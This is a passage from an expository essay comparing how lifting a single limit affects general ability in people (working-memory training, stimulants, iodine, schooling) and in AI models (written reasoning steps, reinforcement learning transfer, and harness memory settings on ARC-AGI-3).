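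GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which Fourati points out is closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no common unit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more general criticism that, although the theory of human abilities is well established, scorers still choose the weights, the formula and the rules about memory aids.

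Researchers still use the 2025 scores, although much stronger models have since appeared. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026), for example, takes its figures for a leading model from them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he cited no definition or test.

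The same analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same both times, so losing its reasoning between moves apparently lowered its score by about 37 percentage points, which looks like a bottleneck.

### One factor in language models

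Language models show the human pattern more strongly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had found a figure of about 66 per cent among 591 models. They preferred to call the factor achievement, because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

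Krakauer followed the factor over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks, it accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. Some of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything, but the factor still accounted for 77 per cent after he removed the trend over time.

Krakauer also found signs that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92 per cent among models from the year to March 2024 but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contains only four models, and he calls the result provisional. Some of the benchmarks had also become too easy. If every model scores about 95 per cent on a test, the small remaining differences are mostly noise, which does not correlate with scores on other tests.

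The negative correlations Krakauer found after subtracting the general factor are also weaker evidence of specialised abilities than he takes them to be. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. But the factor was almost a plain average of the five scores, and what is left after subtracting an average must add up to about zero, so if one remainder is positive, others have to be negative. With five benchmarks whose remainders vary equally, the average correlation would be −0.25 even if the models had no specialities at all.

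The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. Larger language models tend to do better on every benchmark, so their scores on different benchmarks correlate, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects a language model's capabilities and those capabilities affect its scores, allowing for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared in this statistical model, which fitted the data better than standard factor analysis and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than methods that ignore measurement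 error.

If Kearns is right, engineers can already raise nearly every score by training a larger model. But a larger model differs from a smaller one in knowledge, reasoning and much else, so its higher scores are not evidence that removing one particular limit would have a similar effect.

Some abilities also lie outside the general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. The comparison covered at most ten models, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with a high general score is good at everything.

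### Why correlations do not predict the effect of a change

The same correlation can arise in ways that have quite different consequences. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5, and training raises the score on one of them by 10 points. The gain on the other depends on why they correlate:

| Explanation | What makes the correlation 0.5 | Gain on the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | Each test has a $\lambda$ of about 0.71 | 0 points |
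| Mutual support | $M$ is about 0.27 | 2.7 points |
| Overlapping processes | Each test uses half the processes | 5 points |

The single-cause figure assumes that training improves only the skill specific to the first test. The figure for overlapping processes assumes that training improves all the processes behind that test equally. The figure for mutual support applies only after both abilities have had time to develop. Measuring the correlation more precisely would not help choose between the three explanations, because they all fit it equally well.

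People who differ in one ability usually differ in many other ways, including their health, schooling and genes. Language models likewise differ in size, data and training all at once. Correlations across people or models show which strengths tend to occur together, but they may not predict what happens when an engineer lifts one limit and leaves everything else the same.

An engineer may also raise an ability far beyond the range found in the data. No one tested can hold forty unrelated items in mind, so human test scores can't show what such a person could do. The benefit of holding more items might stop at ten because something else becomes the limit, or it might grow as new kinds of reasoning become possible.

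The direct way to learn how one ability affects the others is to change only that ability and then test the others. Reynolds notes that such experiments are largely impossible with people and difficult with AI systems whose internals outsiders can't access. Developers who can modify their own models are much better placed to run them.

### The objection to a single scale

All of this assumes that a mind can have more or less general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that but deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. But there are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and they see no natural way to decide how much each counts. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while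 an equally plausible one gives a very different score.

They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. If so, a bizarre mistake would not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it. A high IQ test score would not prove that a system has broad abilities either.

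Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program can describe. But the length of that program depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that the choice of language can completely change how intelligent an agent appears, so the score still depends on a choice of weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument from poor correlations between different abilities is weaker, because the correlations are often strong within a group of similar minds. If one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in language models' test scores, a single number captures most of the differences between them on those tests. Epoch AI publishes such a number, which puts Gemini 3 Pro at about 153 and GPT-5.5 Pro at about 162, give or take two or three points. A scale that works well for language models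 may still be useless for comparing one with a person or a crow, whose abilities come in different combinations.

One compromise is to publish a profile of scores instead of a total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of a representative sample of adults that the system outperforms on each. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A system that gets around a limit by taking notes would therefore get credit for the result, even though the underlying model had not changed.

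Some comparisons of general ability don't depend on how the separate abilities are weighted. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, so it can't rank below GPT-4 under any choice of weights or any of Fourati's means. Likewise, lifting one limit without making anything else worse can't lower a mind's general ability on any such scale. The weights matter for judging how large the gain is, and they matter even more when lifting one limit makes something else worse. For example, separate representations let a network do several tasks at once but slow down its learning.

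## What lifting one limit has done for people

Process overlap theory predicts that a better working memory would help with many unpractised tasks. Psychologists have tested this prediction on thousands of people, so improving working memory is the best-studied attempt to raise general ability by lifting one human limit.

### Why working memory looked promising

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, and psychologists often measure it with pattern puzzles such as Raven's matrices. People with a large working memory tend to do well on these puzzles, but estimates of the correlation vary widely. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reports estimates from 0.48, the average over 86 samples, to 0.80–0.90. The highest come from Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal, who concluded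 in 1990 that reasoning ability is little more than working-memory capacity. Most of the higher estimates come from studies that combine several tests of each ability, which removes much of the random error in any single test.

The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variance two measures share, so these figures correspond to 23 to 81 per cent. Part of the link may come from the choice of tests. Kyllonen and Christal measured reasoning partly with arithmetic problems and working memory partly with mental arithmetic, so anyone good at arithmetic would do well on both.

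Hagemann's team also looked for a direct effect. They gave 60 people difficult matrix puzzles together with one of four distracting tasks. Distraction that occupied the control of attention lowered the puzzle scores and accounted for 15 per cent of their variance. The same set of distractions accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in working-memory scores. Working memory therefore limits reasoning, but so do other things. The experiment only reduced capacity, so it does not show whether adding capacity would improve reasoning.

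### The first training results

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* that training could improve reasoning. They used a double version of the N-back task, which Yong (2008) describes in *Single memory training task improves overall problem-solving intelligence*. Every three seconds, a white square appeared somewhere on a screen while a voice read out a letter. Trainees had to say whether the square's position, the letter or both matched those from N steps earlier. N went up as they improved, so the task never became easy.

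Half of the 70 students trained for about 25 minutes a day, for between 8 and 19 days. They then improved more than the other students on matrix puzzles they had not practised, and those who trained for longer gained more. But the training had no effect on reading span, another standard test of working memory. If the students reasoned better because they could hold more in mind, their reading span scores should have risen too.

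Researchers compare such results by calculating an effect size, which (apart from a small correction) is

$$g = \frac{\text{gain of trained group} - \text{gain of control group}}{\text{standard deviation before training}}.$$

The formula subtracts the control group's gain because people usually do better the second time they take a test. If trained people gain 6 points, controls gain 3 and the standard deviation is 15, the effect is 0.2.

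*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, a meta-analysis by Au, Sheehan and colleagues (2015), pooled 20 studies of N-back training in healthy adults. They found an average gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points, after a few weeks of practice.

### What an active control group rules out

The control students in the 2008 experiment took the tests twice and did no training in between. The trained students had spent weeks on a demanding exercise and may have expected to improve, so they may have tried harder on the second test. An active control group spends the same time on another activity that seems just as worthwhile but lacks the component being tested. If both groups gain equally, expectation, effort or contact with the researchers could explain the gain.

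No control activity is perfect. Participants may expect more from a memory exercise than from a card game, which would make the training look better than it is. If the control activity itself helps people reason, the comparison will understate the training's benefit.

Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, gave young adults 20 sessions of either dual N-back or tracking moving objects. Both groups became much better at their own task and were still better six months later. Neither group improved on any other test more than an untrained third group did. In a similar experiment by Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013), the N-back trainees scored slightly lower on six of eight tests of fluid intelligence after training than before.

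Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 experimental comparisons from 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Working memory training does not enhance older adults' cognitive skills*, combined 43 studies of 2,140 people with an average age of 60 or more. In these studies, training had an effect size of 0.877 on the trained tasks, 0.274 on other memory tasks and 0.121 on other abilities. Among those with active control groups, the effect size on other abilities was −0.008.

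Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm (2022), in *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, list the results of these and other reviews, including one of N-back training in adults by Anna Soveri and colleagues. In all three reviews shown here, the effect on other abilities is much smaller with active controls:

| People trained | Trained tasks | Other memory tasks | Other abilities, untreated controls | Other abilities, active controls |
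|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages (2016) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Adults, N-back only (2017) | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Adults aged about 60 or over (2019) | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.01 |

In the 2016 review, "other abilities" means nonverbal reasoning, and the first two figures come from studies with active controls. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that the studies that improved working memory most were not the ones that improved other abilities most. This is hard to explain if a larger working memory was producing the gains in other abilities.

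### A longer course of training

Most training studies are short, with a median of about eight hours. People use their working memory all day, so a few extra hours may be too little to change it. Watrin and colleagues therefore trained 112 German pupils, aged about 14 or 15 at the start, for two school years. The pupils spent an hour every fortnight on three tasks: putting letters in alphabetical order in their heads, keeping track of several changing numbers, and N-back. Another 113 pupils took only the tests at the beginning and end.

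The trained pupils scored 2.37 standard deviations higher on what the three tasks had in common, which is a huge effect. They scored 0.08 standard deviations higher in fluid intelligence and 0.10 lower in general knowledge, but neither difference was reliably distinguishable from zero.

The researchers did not assign pupils to groups at random, and over 40 per cent of those who started the training were missing from the final analysis. But the controls were untreated, and the pupils who stayed were probably the keenest. Both flaws are more likely to create a false benefit than to hide a real one. The study is weaker evidence against a very small benefit, which could go undetected in a sample of 225, or against a benefit from daily training.

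### The defenders' replies

Au's group replied to its critics in 2016 that expectation does not explain why studies with untreated controls found larger effects. If it did, active controls should improve more than untreated ones, since only active controls have a reason to expect improvement. In the N-back studies they did not, and in the few studies that included both kinds of control group, the two did equally well. The studies with untreated controls found larger effects because their trained groups improved more. They also differed from the studies with active controls in other ways, such as where they took place and how much they paid participants.

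This is a good objection to the placebo explanation, but it doesn't explain the larger gains or remove the doubts about individual studies. The 2016 review did find a small benefit of 0.15 from N-back training in adults, even with active controls. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2017) examined the five largest effects behind the positive result for adults. All five came from groups of fewer than 20 people who took a single reasoning test. In four of them, the control group's score fell by more than the trained group's score rose. For example, if the trained group gains 1 point, the control group loses 3 and the standard deviation is 10, the calculated effect is 0.4, even though the trained group hardly improved.

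The defenders' strongest evidence is a randomised trial in German primary schools, in which six- and seven-year-olds did working-memory exercises as part of the normal school day. Their working memory improved, and the improvement lasted. They also did better than other classes in geometry, on Raven's matrices and at resisting impulses, and these gains became fully visible only after about a year. Three to four years later, they were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

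If abilities support each other's growth during childhood, we would expect a delayed benefit, which a study that tests children immediately after training would miss. But this result comes from one trial, and earlier reviews of training in children found little effect beyond memory tasks. Another group needs to repeat the trial.

### Reviews since 2025

*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies of 3,492 healthy people. It separated tasks that only require people to remember a list from tasks such as N-back, which require them to keep replacing what they remember. Training on tasks like N-back had an effect of 0.120 on abilities outside working memory, and training on lists had an effect of 0.008. This difference could easily be chance. The review also included studies with any kind of control group, and in the earlier reviews,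 averages of this size shrank when they included only studies with active control groups.

Commercial programs have done no better. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) reviewed 50 studies of Cogmed, the best-known program, and found effects close to zero on intelligence, attention, language and mathematics. The benefit on memory tests was smaller when the tests did not resemble the training games. *Cogmed cognitive training for working memory* (Paradela, 2025) found that adults' memory gains in 11 randomised trials mostly disappeared within months.

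Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, randomly assigned 103 people aged 60 to 84 to three months of either a brain-training app or ordinary card and board games on a phone. The app's users improved at its games but did no better than the other group on any other test, including an N-back task much like two of the app's games.

In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* (2026), older adults who practised several mental-control skills became better than an active control group at remembering to do things later, such as buying pens while out shopping. Those who trained only working memory improved only at regular errands. For people with mild cognitive impairment, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) reports average effects near zero at least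 12 weeks after training, but there were too few good trials to rule out a modest benefit.

### How one student remembered 79 digits

People can become much better at a memory task with practice, as an experiment published by Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon in 1980 shows. Their participant, a student known as S.F., had an ordinary memory. For about an hour a day, three to five days a week, he listened to random digits at a rate of one a second and repeated them. Each list was one digit longer than the last if he had just answered correctly, and one digit shorter if he had made a mistake. He could repeat seven digits at first, and 79 after 20 months and more than 230 hours of practice.

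S.F. was a keen runner, and he learned to turn groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for a mile. When digits didn't make a sensible time, he could turn them into an age, so 893 became 89.3, a very old man. He later learned to arrange these groups into larger ones, which let him recall them in order.

Two tests showed that his working memory had not grown. After he had practiced for three months, the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, and his span dropped to about six. They also gave him lists of digits that could not be read as running times, and he did little better than when he started. Even at his best, he almost never put more than four digits in one group.

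In Miller's terms, S.F. had learned to make bigger chunks. He used a lifetime of knowledge about running to store digits in long-term memory within seconds. This bypassed the limit for digits but not for letters. Practice at doing two tasks together has a similarly narrow benefit, though it may work by separating the tasks' representations instead.

The trainees in other studies probably learned less elaborate tricks. Watrin and colleagues think their pupils mainly came to use the same capacity more efficiently. If so, the training studies are strong evidence that practising memory tasks doesn't raise general ability, but weak evidence about what a larger working memory would do. Nobody has yet shown that they enlarged anyone's working memory, so the results don't refute process overlap theory, and the effect of doubling the number of items a person can hold in mind is still unknown.

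### Stimulant drugs

Stimulants act directly on the brain rather than teaching a technique, so they might in principle help with any demanding task, but their average benefits in healthy people are small. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of three drugs and found an overall effect of 0.21 for methylphenidate, a common treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 0.12 for modafinil, which keeps people awake. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. Most of these trials used simple laboratory tests, such as recalling words or watching for a signal.

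Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested the same three drugs on harder problems in 2023. Participants were given items of different weights and values and had to choose the most valuable set a bag could carry. This is difficult because a good first choice can rule out the best answer. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms, and there is a 6-kilogram item worth £30 and two 5-kilogram items worth £24 and £20. The £30 item is worth the most per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, which together are worth £44.

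Forty healthy young adults each attempted such problems once on each of the three drugs and once on a placebo, without knowing which they had taken. On the drugs they worked harder, spending longer on each problem (about 50 per cent longer on methylphenidate) and trying more moves. But each move achieved less, and their final bags were worth slightly less than on the placebo. Their chance of finding the best selection, about one in two, did not change significantly.

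The participants' moves also became more random on the drugs. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Some of this could be chance, because people with unusually good or bad results tend to score closer to the average next time, but that alone would not reverse their order. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increased motivation but reduced the quality of effort.

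The experiment tested one dose of each drug on one kind of problem, and none of the participants had ADHD, so it provides little evidence about patients. However, lack of effort evidently did not limit these healthy volunteers' scores, and more persistence helps only if the extra moves are good.

### Iodine and schooling

Some changes do raise scores on a wide range of tests. The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that guide brain growth before birth and in early childhood. In 2005, Ming Qian and colleagues combined 37 Chinese studies covering more than 12,000 children in total. Children from severely deficient areas scored about 12 IQ points lower than those from areas with enough iodine. Where mothers and babies received iodine supplements, children scored almost 9 points higher than children in deficient areas without supplements.

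Iodine-deficient areas often have other disadvantages, which could explain part of the gap. Randomised trials avoid this problem. In 2006, Michael Zimmermann and colleagues gave 310 iodine-deficient Albanian schoolchildren a capsule of iodised oil or a placebo. Six months later, the children given iodine did better on four of seven tests, including matrix puzzles.

The benefit of iodine seems to stop once people have enough of it. When Sueppong Gowachirapant and colleagues gave iodine to mildly deficient pregnant women in India and Thailand, the children's IQ at the age of five or six was no higher than with a placebo. Iodine repairs damage to a process the whole brain depends on, which explains why the gain is so broad, but it does not raise a healthy brain above its normal level.

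Schooling can raise healthy people's IQ scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering over 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points, averaging about 3.4. Some of their evidence comes from laws that made whole age groups stay at school longer, so the result is not just due to cleverer pupils choosing to stay. Each extra year required by these laws added about two points.

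An average gain of 3.4 IQ points from a year at school is about 0.23 standard deviations, almost exactly the benefit that Au's group attributed to N-back training. But a school year includes several hundred hours of lessons in many subjects, while a typical N-back course takes about ten hours. It would be surprising if ten hours on one task improved reasoning as much as a year at school.

Researchers disagree about whether schooling raises general intelligence (g), which would lift scores on every test, or only improves specific skills. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested these possibilities on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. In the best-fitting model, education improved specific skills but had no effect on g.

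Evidence from Sweden supports the same conclusion. Young men there took ability tests on nearly random dates before military service, so some had spent more days at school than others when they were tested. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues found in 2015 that extra school days raised scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge but not on logic or spatial puzzles.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that schooling improved every broad type of ability they examined. Schooling could do this by raising g, or by teaching enough separate skills to cover most tests. The difference matters less if general intelligence means success at many kinds of task, because a person with many useful skills can reach more goals either way. It still matters for engineering, because if schools teach separate skills, a designer who hopes to copy the benefit would need to supply a whole curriculum instead of changing one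 component.

### AI tools as an aid

AI tools can now do part of a person's reasoning, remembering and writing, so they bypass several limits at once. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students performed after losing access to such a tool. Students given an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had never had AI.

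Working scientists can keep using AI, so the main question for them is how much more they achieve with it. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, the scientists estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week, a large gain even if the estimates are somewhat too high.

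Yet 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Suppose researchers in a laboratory think of six ideas a month and can test four, so their backlog grows by two a month. If AI helps them think of twelve ideas a month but test only five, the backlog grows by seven a month.

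In that example the limit has moved from thinking of ideas to testing them, and the laboratory's output has risen by a quarter instead of doubling. The longer list may still be worth having, because a laboratory that tests five ideas out of twelve can choose better ones than one that tests four out of six, if its scientists can tell in advance which ideas are promising.

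## What repairing one weakness has done for AI systems

Developers can change one thing in an AI model and test it against an unchanged copy, which nobody can do with a person. Most new models differ from the last in many ways at once, but a few experiments isolate one change. Many of these concern the same weakness, a lack of room to work things out before answering.

### Written steps as working space

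A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the earlier ones have produced. A model that has to answer at once can therefore carry out only so many steps in sequence, however hard the question is. If it writes down an intermediate result first, that text joins the context window and the next pass through the layers starts from it. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer can carry out roughly

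$$L\,(T+1)$$

steps in sequence. With 100 layers, an immediate answer allows 100 steps, and an answer after 500 tokens of working allows about 50,000.

In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues tested transformers on tasks that have to be done in order, such as tracking five objects through a long series of shuffles. Shallow transformers did well if they wrote out their intermediate results, but mostly failed if they answered immediately.

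The written steps also store information, so a model that has written "subtotal: 412" can look the number up later instead of relying on internal codes that interfere with each other. As with pointing in vision models, this bypasses the limit without changing the layers that cause it.

The best-known demonstration is from 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues gave Google's PaLM model school mathematics problems. When the prompt included a few example questions with only their answers, the model got 18 per cent of the problems right. When the examples also showed the working, the model wrote out its own and accuracy rose to 57 per cent, with no change to the model itself. In a further test, the researchers had models produce a row of dots in place of the working. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Putting the working after the answer did not help much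 either.

Writing out reasoning steps helps models a lot on some kinds of task but little on others. Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers in 2024 and found that it raised average scores on mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation from 45.5 to 56.9, but on other tasks only from 56.1 to 56.8. It can also lower accuracy. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) showed models strings of letters that followed hidden rules and asked whether new strings followed the same rules. People do worse on this task when they try to put their reasons into words, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points when it reasoned first.

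### Training a model to use the space

When a model works through a problem in more steps, one wrong step can spoil everything after it, so the model has to detect errors and go back. Ordinary text contains few examples of this, because people publish their solutions without the false starts.

Reinforcement learning can supply the missing practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version in January 2025. Its model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks each final answer and gives it a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in each attempt more or less likely according to

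$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for that group of attempts and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A success on a problem that the model usually fails thus counts for more than a success on an easy one.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its answers grew much longer during training, and it began to re-examine earlier steps without having been shown how. Its reasoning also became hard to read and mixed languages, presumably because the reward did not depend on either.

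Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new ability or only brings out what the model already had. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models without this training hundreds of attempts at each problem and found that they solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. On this view, training makes rare successes reliable. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied problems, and it solved some that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. The distinction may not matter much to users, because few people can sort through hundreds of answers to find the right one.

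### What mathematical training does to other skills

Developers favour mathematics for this training because a program can check the answers. If better reasoning in mathematics made a model better at reasoning in general, it would be just the kind of repair that the argument for large general gains needs. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) looked for such transfer in over 20 openly available reasoning models, all of them strong at mathematics. It measured transfer with an index that, in simplified form, is

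$$\text{transferability} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}.$$

If a model's mathematics score rises by half, from 40 to 60, and its coding score rises by a tenth, from 50 to 55, the index for coding is the second gain divided by the first, or 20 per cent. A negative index means the other skill got worse. The gains carried over to other fields in only some models.

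These models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on one model, Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems. They trained one version to imitate written solutions and another by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Both improved at mathematics. The reinforcement learning version also improved in other fields, but the imitation version tended to lose general skills, and its internal representations and word choices shifted much further from the original model's. This fits the earlier finding that a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers.

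Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper contrast when they changed the rules of a task after training. In one task, a model followed a route through a city using compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" instead. In the other, it combined four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The table gives accuracy under the new rules:

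| Training under the old rules | Route, new directions | Cards, new values |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.8% | 11.5% |
| Further reinforcement learning | 91.8% | 15.0% |
| Further imitation | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The model learned the old rules so firmly through imitation that it could hardly do anything else. Reinforcement learning did better on both tasks, but its gain on the card game was small, and this was near transfer, to a variant of the same game.

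How far the gains spread also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning in six fields. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved even when the training came from other fields, but performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only with training in the same field. Cheng and colleagues point out that pretraining data include a great deal of mathematics, coding and science and much less of the other three. Better reasoning seems to help most where the model already has the relevant knowledge, as one would expect if a right answer requires both.

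Repairing one weakness can also make a system worse at something else. Tingchen Fu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models mathematics problems with simple extra instructions, such as a limit on length or a word to include. Models trained to reason at length often became worse at following these instructions, and followed them less often as their reasoning grew longer.

So training an AI model in one field can improve its performance in quite different ones, whereas working-memory training has mostly failed to produce such far transfer in people. However, training on the same mathematics problems led to broad gains with one method and losses with another. These experiments also used fairly small open models, and leading developers now train on many kinds of task at once, which leaves fewer untrained tasks that transfer could improve.

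### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

Changing the software around a model is an even cleaner experiment than training the model, because the weights stay the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this software, called a harness, controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how its context is managed.

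The most striking results come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on these simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the standard harness. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

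OpenAI's version kept the reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record grew too long it used compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now publishes results for both kinds of harness. It calls the second kind a provider adapter, because it uses features that a model's own developer supplies. These are the best scores with each, the later ones as reported by thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

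| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores compare a model's number of moves with a human baseline, so 63 per cent does not mean that the model finished 63 per cent of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows how memory interacts with reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the model scored 17.5 per cent when set to reason a little before each move and 62.7 per cent when set to reason as much as possible. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, it scored 98.0 and 98.6 per cent at the same settings. More reasoning could partly make up for lost memory, but it added little when the earlier reasoning was preserved. Scores in the standard harness did not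 always rise with effort, since the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off, more than it did with a little.

The repair helped a weaker model less. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and still scored only 38.3 per cent, so something else was limiting it. The later models apparently didn't have that other limitation, and memory was their main bottleneck. Nobody can tell how much larger the gain might have been, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent.

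The standard harness takes away something the model normally has in ChatGPT and Codex, which use both settings, so the model is regaining an ability here, not acquiring a new one. The comparison is like testing a chess player who forgets every plan after each move, then letting her remember them. It shows how badly a strong reasoner does without continuity, but is weaker evidence of what better-than-normal memory would add.

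ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should manage with it. Models can carry notes forward under this harness, so the test partly measures how well they select what to write down. GPT-6 Astra devised a compact notation, writing entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2 per cent, according to Faisal. Good notes can evidently recover much of what the harness deletes.

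The adapted settings were not built for these games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as developers report them along with the cost. OpenAI says other public tests have given low scores because their software discarded the model's earlier reasoning, but it gives no figures. The settings should help with any task that takes many turns, but they cannot help with a single question because there is no earlier reasoning to keep.

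Robots provide a comparison outside games. Robocurve, a company, had GPT-6.2 Astra stand three bottles upright with a pair of robotic arms, first with the original control software and then with tools that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response each time. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and that the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Ten attempts with each setup is a small sample, but if the new tools made no difference, the chance that all five failures would occur with the original software is under 2 per cent. The bottleneck in this task was the delay between deciding and acting, rather than memory or reasoning.

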